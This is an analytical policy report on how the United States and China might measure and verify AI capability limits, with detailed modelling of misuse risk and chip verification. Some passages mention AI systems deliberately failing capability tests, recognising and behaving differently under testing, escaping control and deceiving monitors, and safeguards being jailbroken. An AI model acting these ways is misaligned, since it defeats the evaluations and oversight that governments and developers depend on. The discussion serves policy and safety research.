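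Ivanov's study suggests that a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds. The study used loss and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models on a combined test index. All 19 had published weights (the numbers that define a trained model). At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The estimate assumes that this pattern holds for the most advanced private models, and that developers would not shift more effort into reinforcement learning under a cap.

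Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add test results after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues for tracking the share of new model development done by AI. Pachocki had not proposed using loss alone, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

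### Time horizons and combined scores

METR's time horizon measures what a finished system can do. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, so that the testers know how long each one takes. The AI system then tries the same tasks, and the testers fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a METR researcher explains what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

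A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a system can reliably do 27 hours of work. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. A passing mark may also overstate the quality of the work. One study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

Combined indices draw on a wider range of tests. Single tests wear out as systems improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. Scores cannot honestly go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from educational testing called item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.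 In a simple form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the system's ability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. Suppose system X scores 73% on an easy test and system Z scores 27% on a hard one. With a = 1, X is one unit above the difficulty of its test and Z is one unit below. If other systems have taken both tests and shown that the hard one is three units harder, Z is the more able system by one unit. New tests can therefore replace old ones without breaking the scale.

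The score still depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on three of four measures. The exception was built from a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

Trends also differ between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The calibration problem from the nuclear tests could therefore arise even between two American companies.

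### Tests of dangerous abilities

The most direct approach is to test for the abilities that worry governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate important steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is called the uplift. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37. Narrowing this range would take more volunteers and probably more time. The tasks may also be too dangerous to show to a rival government.

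| Measure | Who can calculate it | How well it tracks dangerous ability | An easy way to look weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or inspectors who can see the chips and their running time | Poorly, and less well as methods improve | Leave some of the computing out of the count |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the base model and the test text | Partly, but it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning | Change the training so that the score worsens |
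| Time horizon | Anyone with the finished system and timed tasks | Fairly well for software and AI research | Submit a weaker version |
| Combined index | Anyone with the finished system and the tests | Fairly well for general ability | Submit a weaker version, or choose unsuitable tests |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Specialists with the system and sensitive material | Most directly, but one danger at a time | Have the system fail on purpose |

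Kaplan argues that a company has little reason to lower its combined index score, since doing so would require selling a worse product or lying. This argument is weaker for states, because a government laboratory has no customers to lose and a state could submit its ordinary commercial model while keeping a stronger one secret.

None of these measures alone could play the role of sulphur, but RAINS also combined several quantities, from fuel use to deposition. A joint AI model could take reported computing power as an input, use loss as an early estimate of capability, and check that estimate against jointly run tests of finished systems. The limit should probably apply to the test results, because they come closest to what the two governments fear.

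### Two languages and two sets of tests

American companies can't yet directly compare their own measures of AI capability. Anthropic's first Claude model, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313, and OpenAI's strongest internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, but the companies tested their models on different texts. Their test indices have the same problem. *Epoch AI*, a reference page, explains that Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on private tests and is not directly comparable with Epoch's. For example, Anthropic's version gives o3 a score of 149, while Epoch's gives it 147.

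*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that the score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose model A splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and model B splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. A has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 500 and B's is 480, so B predicts the passage better. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text.

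Dividing a model's loss by the length of the text does not allow a fair comparison between languages. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 characters in English and 300 in Chinese, and an American and a Chinese model predict the versions in their own languages equally well, each with a total loss of 500. The loss per character is 0.50 in English and 1.67 in Chinese. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes and an English letter as one, so the loss per byte is 0.50 in English and 0.56 in Chinese. Comparing total loss on matching passages would be fairer, although translated text may be easier to predict than an original.

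The two sides could also bargain over the choice of text. A Chinese developer near the limit would prefer a test in English, and an American developer would prefer one in Chinese, because each developer's model would look weaker in the other's language. A jointly built test could use equal amounts of original text in both languages, all written after the models finished training. Ivanov used text newer than any of the models and found that the choice between web text, code and a miscellaneous mix made little difference to the main result. A joint team would need to repeat that comparison with Chinese and English.

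The two sides could avoid some of this by measuring each developer only against its own past. Don't Worry About the Vase accepts that approach as a starting point, since the trend within one family of models matters most at first. But a limit set that way would resemble the flat 30% sulphur cut of 1985, which was measured from each country's own starting level. If each side could improve by the same amount, the side that was ahead would stay ahead, and the other might refuse to sign.

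Time horizons depend less on language when the tasks are in computer code, but the two sides would need to agree on whose working speed to use. If Chinese engineers finished METR's tasks 30% faster than the people METR tested, a 27-hour horizon would become 19 hours. At the current rate of progress, AI would then reach a fixed limit nearly two months later.

### Nine months to a limit

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. From 27 hours, the time left is

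3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9.2 months

which is late August 2027. If the true horizon is already 54 hours, twice the measured one, the date moves forward by 3.6 months to early May. If it is only 13.5 hours, the date moves back to December.

RAINS took 11 years from the start of the project to the Oslo protocol. At this pace, the horizon would double about 37 times in 11 years, from 27 hours to more than a billion years of full-time work. That figure is not a forecast, but on the same trend the horizon would reach a century of work in less than four years, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that "we do not know how to think about systems" that can do tasks of that length.

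The measurement could fall behind sooner, because timing a task properly requires a person to do it. Once horizons pass about 580 hours, a person working full time would need more than 3.6 months to finish one task, and the horizon would double before they finished. On the current trend, horizons would reach that length in early 2028. Testers would then have to rely on estimates of how long tasks take, or on some other measure.

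The modellers would also have to allow for progress between updates. Suppose the measured horizon could be half the true one, and the parties want to be sure that no system passes 160 hours before the next update. They would have to act at a lower reading:

| Time between updates | Growth in the meantime | Reading at which to act | Time until then, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 66 hours | 4.6 months |
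| 3 months | 1.8 times | 45 hours | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 25 hours | Already passed |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 hours | Already passed |

With yearly updates, the parties would have had to act long before November 2026. Monthly updates would leave them more time but require almost continuous testing.

A joint model could probably be rebuilt that fast if the parties had already agreed on its structure. With RAINS, assembling the data and persuading people took longer than writing the program, and persuasion may not be any faster for AI. The two governments would therefore need to settle early the equations, the kinds of test and the response to each reading, and leave the numbers to a technical team that could update them every month.

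Ordinary treaty procedures would be too slow for each update. The 2012 changes to the Gothenburg protocol took more than seven years to become binding, long enough for about 25 doublings at the present pace. MIRI's draft allows changes to its thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China. That would allow quick changes, but either country might still delay a stricter limit while its own systems kept improving.

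## Can the step from capability to harm be modelled well enough to set a limit?

Negotiators cannot work out where to set a limit from a capability score alone, just as they could not from tonnes of sulphur. RAINS users got their targets from the later parts of the model, which calculated where the sulphur landed, how much the land could tolerate and what cuts would cost. Each of those parts has a rough counterpart for AI. Researchers have started to model the harm AI could help people do, mainly through cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their estimates often span a factor of ten or more.

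### The rest of the RAINS chain

The transfer matrix in RAINS gave the share of each country's sulphur that landed in each place. Harm from AI crosses borders too, since criminals can use a foreign AI system to attack a hospital on another continent. The closest thing to a matrix entry is a multiplier for how openly a developer releases a system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 1 for a system that the public can use online. It is lower for a system open only to vetted customers, and can be higher for one whose weights anyone can download. These multipliers are guesses, whereas EMEP could compare its matrix with measurements.

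Countries' contributions to the harm also can't be added together as they could for sulphur. Suppose an American system and a Chinese system would each lead to one extra successful attack a year if it were the only one available. If the two are equally useful to attackers, having both available may still lead to only one extra attack a year. If the United States withdraws its system, attackers switch to the Chinese one and the harm stays the same. One country's restraint might achieve nothing until the other joins in. That is a good reason for a joint limit, but it means a model can't assign each country a share of the harm.

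The counterpart of the critical load is a level of risk that the parties will tolerate. Other industries have such levels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For nuclear power, SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. If 400 reactors are running, that allows one accident every 25 years, so experience will eventually show whether the estimates are badly wrong. A tolerable level of AI risk has no starting point comparable to the lake chemistry that scientists could use for critical loads, although critical loads also involved value judgements, as Patt pointed out.

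For AI, the cost curve becomes the cost of safeguards plus the value of the benefits forgone. Developers can add up what they spend on monitoring and vetting customers, but the value of a system that nobody was allowed to build is much harder to estimate and probably much larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its proposed halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. How much a country loses by giving up a lead also depends on what its rival does, whereas a scrubber cost Poland the same whether or not Britain bought one.

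### How an AI risk model works

Modellers begin with a scenario, such as a gang that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. They break it into steps and estimate

harm per year = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm from each success. If every step has to work, P is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If attackers have two routes into a network, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), assuming the two are independent.

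The modellers make the calculation once for attackers without AI and again for attackers with it. The uplift is the second result divided by the first, whereas the laboratory tests described earlier measured it as a difference in percentage points. AI can raise any of the three terms, for example by attracting new attackers or by letting existing ones go after richer victims.

Few of these numbers come from records, so the modellers ask experts. In the method Murray and colleagues use, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain that total is.

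Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and 1% succeed. That is 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. Suppose also that experts estimate AI multiplies that number by between 1.2 and 5, and that a treaty allows AI to add no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year.

| Uplift | Successful attacks a year | Added by AI | Compared with the limit of 0.1 | Share of added attacks that safeguards must stop |
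|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Kept | None |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Just kept | None |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Exceeded threefold | 67% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Exceeded eightfold | 87.5% |

As in the earlier break-even example, the parties only need to know whether the uplift is above or below a threshold, here 1.5, but the experts' estimates range from below it to above it. A developer could cite the low estimate and release the system with no safeguards, while a critic could cite the high one and demand safeguards that stop seven in eight attacks.

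Modest disagreements about each step can leave experts this far apart. An attack with five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, works about 1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 41.5%, the uplift is a factor of 1.2. If it raises each to 55%, the uplift is a factor of about 5.

### Two models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They measured AI capability with two cybersecurity tests, and asked experts how a system that could solve a given test problem would change each number in the model. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts.

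In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent fall in the other two came partly from the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare them, the simulated and human experts roughly agreed on the chances of success but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. According to SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, the human estimates for that scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow by about 40% in eight weeks.

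Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold that could apply to every company. They started from a baseline estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. Their results scale with the baseline, so the uncertainty in the baseline alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low end is far above the figure they used for comparison, the $1 billion in damage specified in a California law on catastrophic AI risks.

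The model seems to give a clear answer despite being very uncertain. But the California figure is for a single incident, whereas about 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other cheap, common crimes. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. Even if defenders cancelled out all of the added cheap crime, about $18 billion of harm would remain, so the conclusion would still hold. It depends more on the success rates and attack volumes, which Anterola and colleagues chose themselves.

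A government that rejected the estimate would also be hard to refute. An extra $68 billion is 14% of a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so it might not show up clearly in the crime figures. The model is even weaker on how much to restrict access, which is the choice negotiators would probably face. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Nobody has measured whether vetting customers achieves that.

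### Biological misuse, and how well experts predict

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti modelled an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack.

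The number of people able to do it rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes that the newly able people are less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) then gave their own estimates. The table also includes the median expert estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters that assumed a different AI capability.

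| Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers (90% range) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The medians are fairly close, but that may only mean that the experts have read the same literature. The top of Righetti's range with AI is almost 90 times the bottom. Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biological weapons and declined to give a figure because the evidence was too thin. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while some of the hardest stages of an attack depend on practical skill.

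A laboratory trial shows how much that difference matters. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use the AI systems of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions.

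Experts underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Most people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A limit based on test scores depends on the link between scores and practical help, which the experts misjudged, although newer systems may help beginners more.

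Learning the result of the trial changed the risk estimates only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer. That could be reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one of several barriers. The two surveys are harder to reconcile. In the earlier one, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but after AI had matched them, the later group's median was still 0.3%. The groups were different and the later one may have counted on safeguards, but a negotiator would still want to know which estimate to use.

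The forecasters' estimates fell within a much narrower range after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. This is some support for building a model jointly, though none of the forecasters was defending a national position.

### Loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems going so far beyond their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. It would probably happen gradually at first. This danger motivates many proposals for an AI limit, but the methods above are least suited to it.

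Cyberattacks and epidemics happen without AI, so modellers can estimate a baseline risk and multiply it by the uplift from AI. Loss of control of an AI system has no such baseline, and there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate its frequency from. If the yearly chance stayed constant, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a chance of up to 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the chance would not stay constant, because each year's systems are more capable than the last.

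Modellers could still break the problem into steps, such as an AI system trying to escape control, monitoring failing to notice, and operators failing to shut it down. If each has a 10% chance, multiplying them gives 0.1%. But a system able to deceive its monitors might also be able to prevent a shutdown. If operators always fail to shut it down once the first two steps have happened, the chance is 1%, ten times higher. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption it found is rarely justified. Checking it soon becomes impractical as parameters are added, since a model with ten has 45 pairs that could be related. A similar assumption in RAINS failed for diesel vehicles, where the errors were all in the same direction.

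Expert opinion does not settle how large the total risk is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and reported that views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing this risk as a research priority. SaferAI's modellers say they are taking a more qualitative approach to it than they did with cyberattacks.

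For now, a joint model could list the conditions under which people might lose control of AI and record what tests show about each. It could not produce a defensible yearly probability of losing control to compare with a limit.

### Too weak for a treaty, or good enough to start with?

The case against using these models in a treaty is strong. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts and found no agreement on the best current method. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the lack of reliable estimates for rare, severe events. The baseline may also become harder to find as AI spreads, because soon few attackers will work without it. A government that disliked a result could choose a different baseline, other experts or another way of combining the steps, and defend each choice in good faith.

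A commenter on SaferAI's post objected that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total risk, they must disagree with the model's structure, and the calculation hides this disagreement. The structure could leave out what matters most. For example, attacks might multiply once they became profitable, and defenders would respond to heavy losses. SaferAI's modellers replied that experts asked only for the total may each be imagining a different scenario, but accepted that treating attackers and defenders as fixed was probably the models' biggest weakness.

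SaferAI argues for going ahead anyway, based on the history of nuclear power. In 1975 American regulators published the first large study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But the study had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such a fault. Because the study's assumptions were written down, others could correct them, and the method became the basis of nuclear safety rules.

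The acid rain negotiators also used a rough convention, the fifth percentile of critical loads, before the science was settled. Both precedents apply only partly to AI. Reactors kept producing operating data, and one regulator had authority over all of them. Errors in the critical loads cost governments money or left some lakes acid. A state that accepts too strict an AI limit could fall behind a rival, and too loose a limit could allow an irreversible disaster.

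A convention seems workable for misuse if both governments treat the number as an agreed trigger rather than a forecast. They would have to decide beforehand how to combine conflicting estimates into one figure. Taking the median would not be enough, because one side could shift it by exaggerating. In the invented example, if five experts from one side estimate an uplift of 1.2 and five from the other estimate 5, the median is 3.1. If the second group then claims 9, the median becomes 5.1. The rule would need to include some penalty for exaggeration, or a trial whose result both sides had promised to accept. For loss of control, even a convention would be hard to set, because there is no agreed range of estimates to choose from.

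### Red lines

The parties could instead skip the estimate of harm and agree on a list of things that no AI system may do or be able to do. Jackson and colleagues compare such red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) also prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds, and recommends that experts agree on them before testing begins.

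The usual difficulty in setting a limit is its wording. Companies' safety policies contain phrases such as "meaningful" help to a novice, which two governments could interpret however they liked. Anterola and colleagues propose a more definite limit for cyberattacks, which a system would cross if it ever completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed amount of computing for each attempt. No system had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that April, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation. The limit does not depend on the $67.9 billion estimate being right.

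The test still needs enough attempts. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and would then pass as safe. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to 8%. The amount of computing also matters, because success rates in this test kept rising as the systems used more of it. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues again avoid estimating harm and instead look for a clear acceleration in AI progress.

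Red lines resemble the flat 30% sulphur cut of 1985. States can agree on them quickly and without a model, but their agreement does not show that a line is in a sensible place. Developers had crossed the red line on cyberattacks before any treaty could adopt it, so it could now trigger safeguards but not prevent the capability from being developed. For loss of control, a red line is probably better than a modelled limit, since a bad estimate of the risk would add little except false precision.

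### What evidence would justify loosening a limit?

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none set out specific conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. Many let a country leave after giving notice, and several arms treaties require it to cite "extraordinary events" first. These clauses allow a single country to withdraw but do not help the parties decide together that the danger has passed.

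A period without serious incidents is the easiest evidence to collect. In the invented example, an uplift of 5 means one successful attack a year on average, so the chance of three years with none is about 5%. Three years without an attack would therefore be strong evidence against the highest estimate. But the chance is 49% with an uplift of 1.2 and 41% with an uplift of 1.5, so three such years would hardly help to show whether AI was below the limit. They would also reflect only the systems the treaty allowed, not the stronger ones that would follow if it were relaxed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

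Tests of safeguards would be more informative, and the parties can use a risk model to work out how good the result has to be. On the highest estimate in the example, they could relax the limit once safeguards stopped 87.5% of the added attacks. The tests would have to be demanding. In one case the paper describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

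For loss of control, the conditions could include methods that fully explain a system's outputs, or mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. Researchers have not achieved either for the most capable systems, and many developers consider such proofs unrealistic. The paper therefore proposes limiting computing power at once and giving a new organisation five years to propose the conditions. Countries could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took the opposite order, with countries agreeing to do research first and accepting binding cuts later.

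If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. A government that wanted to resume development could then reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. If the limit instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to lift it, a government content with the limit could block any change in the same way.

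## How could each side check the other's data without giving away its secrets?

Downwind measuring stations let European governments check, at least roughly, each other's reported sulphur emissions. But nobody can measure an AI system from across a border while its developer keeps it inside a data centre. To build a joint model, the United States and China would have to let each other confirm figures that both have good reasons to hide.

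### What each side would have to report

The modellers would need to know how many AI chips each country has and where they are, but a rival could use those locations as a list of sites to attack. Moscow kept its emissions map secret because of the same worry. For each large training run, the modellers would want to know what methods the developer used and how much computing it took, so they could estimate how much capability a given amount of computing produces. A competitor could copy those methods. The modellers would also need test results on unreleased systems. A rival that saw a high score for cyberattacks would learn of a weapon it might soon face, and the test questions could reveal what a government knows about weak points in its own networks.

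A party could misreport in several ways:

| What a party might do | Effect on the joint model |
|---|---|
| Submit a weaker version of its system | The system seems further from the limit than it is |
| Test the real system but draw out less than it can do | Measured ability is too low, and the shortfall looks like ordinary poor testing |
| Train the system on the test questions | Scores rise without any real gain, so weak safeguards could pass |
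| Leave out a secret project | The model covers only the systems that both sides can see |
| Exaggerate its plans | The party gets an allowance it can meet without giving anything up |

The last of these resembles the generous growth forecast that the Netherlands used in the acid rain talks. If the two governments agree to buy 20% fewer chips than planned, a country that expects to buy 1 million but declares plans for 1.5 million may buy 1.2 million, more than it intended. A developer could also benefit from understating capability. At the current rate of progress, hiding half of its system's time horizon would gain it 3.6 months.

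Test scores can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that having test material in the training data inflates scores. It also points out that telling a system to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, so two honest laboratories could get different scores from the same system. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network attack doubled between two evaluations, though some of that could be luck. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test. Some recent systems also seem to recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

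An inspector who saw a suspiciously low score would therefore struggle to tell whether the other side had lied or had tested poorly. EMEP's experts had the same difficulty with emission reports.

### Which checks are ready?

MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty described earlier, has also surveyed ways of checking compliance. The table's estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and assume strong political support and an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

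| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them at declared sites | High | Under 1 year |
| Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips remotely | High | 2–4 years |
| Confirming that the tested system is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
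| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Fitting chips with a tamper-proof monitoring processor | Medium | 2–5 years |

The harder methods do not seem to have advanced much since then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. For example, chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. On the current trend, AI time horizons would double at least 18 times before they were widespread.

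Governments that could not wait for secure chips would have to give inspectors more access. An inspector who reads a developer's code can confirm today what a secure chip might confirm in several years, but the inspector also learns how the code works.

### Counting chips

Each country would first declare its data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras and gate checks would show whether anyone moved chips afterwards. If a site listed 100,000 chips but 2,000 were missing, inspectors who looked for 150 at random would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. A smaller number of missing chips would be harder to detect, and even 2,000 chips could perform more than 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about two weeks.

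Each side could also check the location of the other's chips. A server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Ansari reports that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts it can have a different machine answer from the approved place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined government.

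American politicians are already arguing about this method because of chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced chips. The US semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

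Undeclared chips are the larger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's search for large data centres had located only 15% of the total.

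Satellites can spot a big data centre by its cooling equipment. In one trial, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each cluster would need at 40% of capacity.

| H100 chips | What an observer could see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
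|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that would be difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to police than the draft treaty's 10²⁴, because breaking it would require a cluster large enough for satellites to spot. But better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous system, so the limit would have to fall towards levels that clusters too small to spot could reach. A government could also disguise a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

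New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, so they would mostly be searching for hidden chips made before the agreement began.

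### Confirming a declared training run

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating small parts of it. While training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the system's weights and records the data it used in between. It gives the other side only a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later, the inspectors choose a few intervals at random. A trusted computer loads the weights saved at the start of each interval, repeats the training on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

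This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. If the developer forged 5% of 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one forgery. But the trusted computer has to handle the weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would need to be confident that it could not leak them.

Verifying that a training run is genuine also does not prove that there was no second one. To rule that out, the operator has to account for nearly all the time its chips were running. Scher and Thiergart explain that this is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run reported as 10²⁵ operations might really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheating operator could claim that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were repeated calculations and use them for something else. Those operations would be enough for five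 runs at the draft treaty's limit.

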